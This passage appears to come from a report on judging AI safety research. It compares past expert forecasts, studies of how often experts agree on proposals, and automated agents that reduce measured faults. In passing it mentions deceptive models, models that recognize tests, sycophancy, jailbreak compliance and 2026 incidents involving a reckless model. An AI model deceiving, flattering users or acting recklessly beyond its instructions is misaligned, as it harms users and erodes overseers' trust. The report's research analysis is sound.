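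He gave his two lowest marks to areas that he expected companies to fund anyway. No company can sell an AI product that fails whenever conditions change, and advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer. He also argued that progress in getting AI to do what a user wants would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them. Habryka later made a similar complaint about RLHF.

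Critch was right about the commercial demand. RLHF became a standard step in making chatbots, and varied training data became the usual way to cope with unfamiliar conditions. He didn't intend his ratings to predict adoption, and judged that way they would look worse than guesses, since preference learning, the most widely adopted program in the table, got the lowest mark. He rated it low for helpfulness because he expected it mostly to help companies model consumers and sell to them. He scored separately whether others were already doing the work.

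The forecasts of neglect are easier to check, but most of them weren't bold. Critch expected all ten areas to become less neglected by 2030, which was likely as long as AI research as a whole kept growing. His more informative prediction was that neglect would fall most, by four points each, in interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Interpretability has since become a large field, so that forecast looks good with four years to go. He also expected interpretability to become a crucial bottleneck in many companies' product development. That was at best half right, because Anthropic has used it to debug a model, but OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's sycophancy, apparently without it.

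His reason for giving research on side effects a middling rating has held up fairly well. The research focused on accidents caused by a single system, and he thought harm to outsiders would be harder to prevent when several parties shared responsibility. Anthropic's 2026 incidents are close to that situation, since they involved a reckless model, mistaken instructions and a partner's open network connection.

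Nobody can yet check how accurate the helpfulness ratings were, because no existential catastrophe has happened and we can't tell how much any of these areas changed the probability of one.

### Christiano's answer from 2021

In a question-and-answer session in April 2021, someone asked for the best examples of safety research that had actually reduced existential risk. Christiano (2021), in *AMA*, replaced this with a more concrete question. Suppose machine learning suddenly jumped to a dangerous level of ability at the companies then training the largest models. Which safety techniques would those companies use? His answers can be compared with what companies did as their models improved more gradually:

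- RLHF with the best available evaluations. This was right, and companies adopted it within two years.
- Ideas about debate and amplification, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He expected a moderate benefit. AI critique is now in use, but it is unclear whether any leading company trains its main models by debate.
- Adversarial training, along with knowledge of how far more varied data solves robustness problems. This was partly right. Varied data is standard, and Anthropic trains its jailbreak classifiers on invented attacks, but training the chatbot itself on attacks did not generalize reliably.
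- Arguments about deceptive AI, which he thought would help people notice warning signs and pause. The record is mixed. Researchers did look for models that recognize tests, and Anthropic paused some training after its incidents, but it found those incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one of its own.
- Interpretability, which he gave a modest chance of exposing a serious problem in a trained model and so averting disaster. This is undecided. It has helped explain several faults, though none that threatened a catastrophe.

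Christiano added that the makeup of companies' safety teams and corporate governance would probably matter a lot, but that both were harder to trace back to safety research.

This is a good record, although Christiano had worked on RLHF and language models at OpenAI, so his first answer drew partly on inside knowledge. He also doubted that his version of the question was very useful for setting priorities, because he thought most research helps indirectly, by making later research easier.

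Critch and Christiano both correctly expected companies to use preference learning, but Critch rated it 1 out of 10 and Christiano ranked it first. They disagreed about whether its use would make disaster less likely, and companies' adoption of it doesn't settle that question. A student who asked both of them for advice in 2021 could have received opposite recommendations.

### How often experts agree

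In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can choose between safety research proposals as experts do. To build the test, they also had to find out how often experts agree with one another.

1. They took 93 proposals written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have led to them. After adding some questions of their own and discarding weak ones, they had 45.
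2. The same model wrote three new proposals for each question.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them worked on each question.
4. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. From all the possible pairs of proposals, the team kept those for which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs.

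Before any discussion or filtering, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched another researcher's only 53 percent of the time. If two judges are each right with probability a, and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If the judges are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 53 percent agreement means each is right about 62 percent of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each is right less often. The proposals may have been hard to judge partly because the model had already discarded its weaker ones, so many of the remaining pairs were probably close in quality.

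Confidence was a useful signal only after discussion. Strongly confident judgments then matched those of researchers who had not taken part in the discussion 68 percent of the time. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49 percent afterward. Baig and colleagues attributed 23 percent of the disagreements to different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize, 21 percent to weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and 17 percent to someone misreading the proposal.

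The team estimated that another expert would agree with the label 77 percent of the time for the final 92 pairs. Someone had found each of these pairs easy to separate, so the figure is too high for choices that funders find difficult.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, just outside the range that guessing could plausibly produce. No other model's score was distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 48 percent at low effort and 60 percent at maximum effort.

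The models erred partly because they dwelt on how well each proposal answered the original question when both proposals answered the same one, although the instructions told judges not to. According to the *TASTE* discussion post, Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs from different questions, so it must have done much worse than chance on the 18 pairs from the same question. Commenters there objected that the human judges had discussed their judgments while the models had not, and that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for a considered opinion. One of the researchers replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion.

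All these percentages measure agreement with experts. No label depends on whether a proposal succeeded when someone carried it out, so a model could score 100 percent while repeating the experts' mistakes.

An experiment could measure success more directly. A funder would pick 20 of the pairs, pay for both proposals in each, and have people who didn't know the original labels judge the results. Computing for the 40 four-month projects would cost at most $2.4 million at the fellowship's limit of $15,000 a month, plus salaries. If the labels matched the judges' choice 77 percent of the time, they would be right in about 15 of the 20 pairs, and guessing would do that well only 2 percent of the time. Four months is long enough to learn whether a project's idea worked, though not whether the project reduced harm.

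### Why a vote among experts may not help

A funder might hope to do better by asking several people. Suppose each of three judges is right 77 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.87.

If three judges comparing pairs of proposals are each right 77 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 87 percent of the time. But researchers read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a research fashion misleads them on one pair in five, and each judge is right 30 percent of the time on those pairs and 89 percent on the others. Each judge is still right about 77 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right only 82 percent of the time. On the pairs where the fashion misleads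 them, the majority is right 22 percent of the time, which is worse than a single judge's 30 percent.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about three directions: mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks; tests of behavior that don't look inside the model; and research on governance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, while companies first found many of their models' faults through tests of behavior. The two technical directions therefore have rather different records, though it is early to judge either.

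Daniel Filan, whom McLean interviewed, recalled that many researchers once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough at the time. He wondered whether researchers were now making the same mistake with language models. Game-playing systems also influenced the 2016 list of safety problems.

Some of the seventeen experts, whom McLean chose partly for their varied opinions, thought AI safety had too little independent thought. They can't represent the whole field, but varied opinions are useful to a funder. Three judges from different backgrounds are likely to share fewer mistakes than three from the same fellowship, even if each is slightly less accurate.

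### When a quick test can replace foresight

Judging proposals in advance matters less when testing them takes little effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, checked the safety scores, and tried to improve them without greatly reducing the model's general ability.

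The agents' best methods substantially reduced the faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help.

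The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because it sets their best methods against what people could devise in one working day. Even so, it suggests that good first guesses help little on tasks like these. If each idea has a 10 percent chance of working, someone who can try 20 has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Someone whose ideas take five years each to test might try only two before the answer is needed, which gives a 19 percent chance.

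Other tests of research taste similarly show models doing better at designing experiments than at choosing problems. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had them plan successive experiments, while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half as much computing, although the uncertainty was large. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

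In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature available in 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but not the specific approaches. Like TASTE, this comparison partly measures how well a model follows the field's opinion, because what researchers publish isn't necessarily what they should have worked on.

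Even with a quick test, someone still has to judge what to measure. Researchers could find out unusually quickly which defenses failed against small image changes, but those tests couldn't show whether real attackers would use such changes. The automated researchers also risk measuring the wrong thing. Studies of sycophancy have reached different conclusions depending on which behavior they measured, so an agent that improves one sycophancy score may not reduce the behavior that hurts people. Chen and colleagues' extra tests reduce this risk, but those tests are also proxies.

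It would make sense to have agents search for methods wherever a quick and trustworthy test exists, and to have experts choose the tests and work on problems that have none. The hardest problems are dangers where the first failure might be irreversible, because researchers can't learn from repeated failures. Researchers can build substitutes, such as models with planted motives, but judging whether a substitute resembles the real danger again takes foresight.

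### Four rules and their exceptions

Because early judgments are unreliable, much of researchers' advice about taste is meant to help them recognize failing projects sooner. The programs in this report offer evidence for and against four common rules.

The first rule is to write down what the work is for before starting it. Research on small image changes shows the risk of not doing so. Gilmer and his co-authors warned in 2018 that few papers on defenses described an attacker who would have to keep changes small. Linear probes are a counterexample, because Alain and Bengio did not set out to build the low-compute monitors that now help guard chatbots. Following the rule still takes little time, provided that writing the statement doesn't become a project of its own. A few of McLean's experts thought that people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact.

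Another rule is to try the simplest alternative early. Google DeepMind's team might have saved months of work on sparse autoencoders by comparing them with linear probes sooner. But a simple alternative can also do well because the test is too easy. Natural language autoencoders added nothing when AI auditors could search the right training data. A team that tested only that case would have missed the method's advantage when the data was unavailable.

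Researchers should also look for the test most likely to end their project and run it themselves. Most of the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 failed against attacks designed for them, and the defenses' inventors could have tried such attacks before publishing. However, the test has to fit the project's purpose. Anthropic's 2025 prototype for blocking jailbreaks would have failed a test that allowed no forbidden answers, but it was worth developing because it was meant to keep untrained people from getting all the answers needed for a weapon.

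Finally, a project should have a review date and a note of what its researchers expect to see by then. In certified defenses, progress at the usual limit for small photographs was so slow that a review after four years would have given researchers a reason to look for other properties to prove. But a missed deadline should not automatically end a project. Christiano's team was late in finishing its first version of RLHF for language models, and a funder who stopped all late projects would have stopped the most widely adopted program of all. Reviewers should therefore ask why the work is late and whether the delay makes the original idea less likely to be right.
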